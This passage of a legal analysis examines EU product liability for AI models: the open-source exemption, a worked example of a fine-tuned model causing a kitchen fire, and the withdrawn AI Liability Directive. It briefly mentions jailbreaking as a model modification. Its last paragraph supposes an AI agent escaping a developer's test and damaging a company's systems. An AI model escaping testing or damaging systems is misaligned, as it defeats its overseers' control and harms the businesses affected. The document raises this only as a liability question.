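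The exemption for open-source software may not cover a model that a company releases for free. The Directive treats free supply in the course of business as commercial, and a laboratory may publish a model to attract customers to its paid services. Januschewsky, who works in communications and is about to test a first app for other users, does not expect the exemption to cover a free tool on a company's website, but is not sure. The same reasoning would apply to most open models from commercial laboratories. A licence that restricts how people use the model might also disqualify it, because the recitals describe open-source software as free for anyone to use and change.

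The AI Act's open-source exemption depends partly on whether a model poses systemic risk, but the product liability exemption does not. A university that publishes a very powerful model could therefore be subject to all the AI Act's duties for that model and still be exempt from product liability.

If a company builds an exempt model into a product that it sells, the company, not the model's developer, is liable for the model's defects. The company cannot use the Directive to recover the compensation it pays from the developer, because only liable parties share the loss. It would need a claim under national law, and open licences usually disclaim that liability. The company should therefore test the model for defects or insure against the risk.

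### A published model in a cooking robot

Suppose Lab, an American company, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights to promote its paid services. Tuner, a German firm with 20 staff, uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune a copy so that it turns recipes into commands for kitchen machines. Maker buys Tuner's version, builds it into a cooking robot and sells the robot under Maker's name. The robot heats oil far beyond a safe temperature and starts a fire that causes a user €200,000 of losses.

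Maker is liable as the robot's manufacturer. A robot that sets fire to oil in normal use has obviously malfunctioned, so the user probably does not need expert evidence about the model to prove the defect. Maker cannot avoid liability by blaming Tuner's component, because Maker chose to build it in.

Tuner is liable if its version of the model was defective and made the robot defective. It can defend itself by proving that the fault lay in Maker's design, for instance because the robot had no independent temperature limit. Tuner probably also made a substantial modification, since it turned a text model into a controller of hot machinery and created a fire hazard. The change might not count as substantial if Lab had assessed and planned for that use.

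Lab probably released its model commercially, so the exemption does not protect Lab. But the user would have to show that Lab's original model was defective, and Lab can argue that the fault probably arose in Tuner's training. If Lab were a university that published the model for research, the user could sue only Maker and Tuner.

The user can collect all €200,000 from Maker. If the national court assigns 70% of the loss to Tuner, Maker can then recover €140,000 from Tuner. If Tuner cannot pay or Maker has waived its claim, Maker bears the whole loss.

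### Compared with the AI Act's compute test

Tuner used far too little compute to become the model's provider under the AI Act. The one-third test sets the threshold at 10^26 operations for Lab's model, and Tuner used a ten-thousandth of that. It may still owe €200,000, because liability depends on how the modification changed the product's purpose and risk. Conversely, a company could retrain a model with half the original compute and improve its translations without creating any new danger. It would generally become a provider, but the retraining would not be a substantial modification for liability purposes.

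The one-third figure comes from non-binding guidelines on who is a provider, so Tuner would have a poor argument if it claimed that the figure is a threshold under EU product safety rules and should decide both questions.

A modification need not involve training. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* reports that Hacker and Holweg class system prompts and document search as insubstantial changes under the AI Act, and jailbreaking as a substantial one. Under the Directive, however, new instructions that put a chatbot in charge of a heater could be substantial, because the test depends on the purpose and the hazard. A modifier can estimate its compute beforehand, but it may not learn whether a court considers its change substantial until after someone is hurt.

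### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue under national negligence law. The directive would have given claimants access to the records that providers of high-risk systems keep under the AI Act, according to *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024). It would also have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's proven fault had caused the AI system's output.

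These rules would have covered types of harm and defendants that product liability does not. Where national law allowed such claims, a company could have used them to sue for its own losses, and a rejected job applicant could have used them to sue for discrimination. A patient could have used them against a hospital that ignored the instructions for an AI system, even though the hospital did not manufacture the system.

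The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between Parliament and the member states, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). Negligence claims therefore still fall under 27 sets of national evidence rules.

Recent incidents have revived the debate over AI liability. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants the law to cover testing and development. Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute said that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large companies' experiments cause harm (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced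 AI?*).

If an AI agent escapes a developer's test and damages a European company's systems, the company cannot claim under the product liability rules, which compensate only individuals. An individual who lost private data might also fail if the developer had never released the model or put it into service in the EU. Both would then have to prove negligence under national law, without the help with evidence that the withdrawn directive might have given them.
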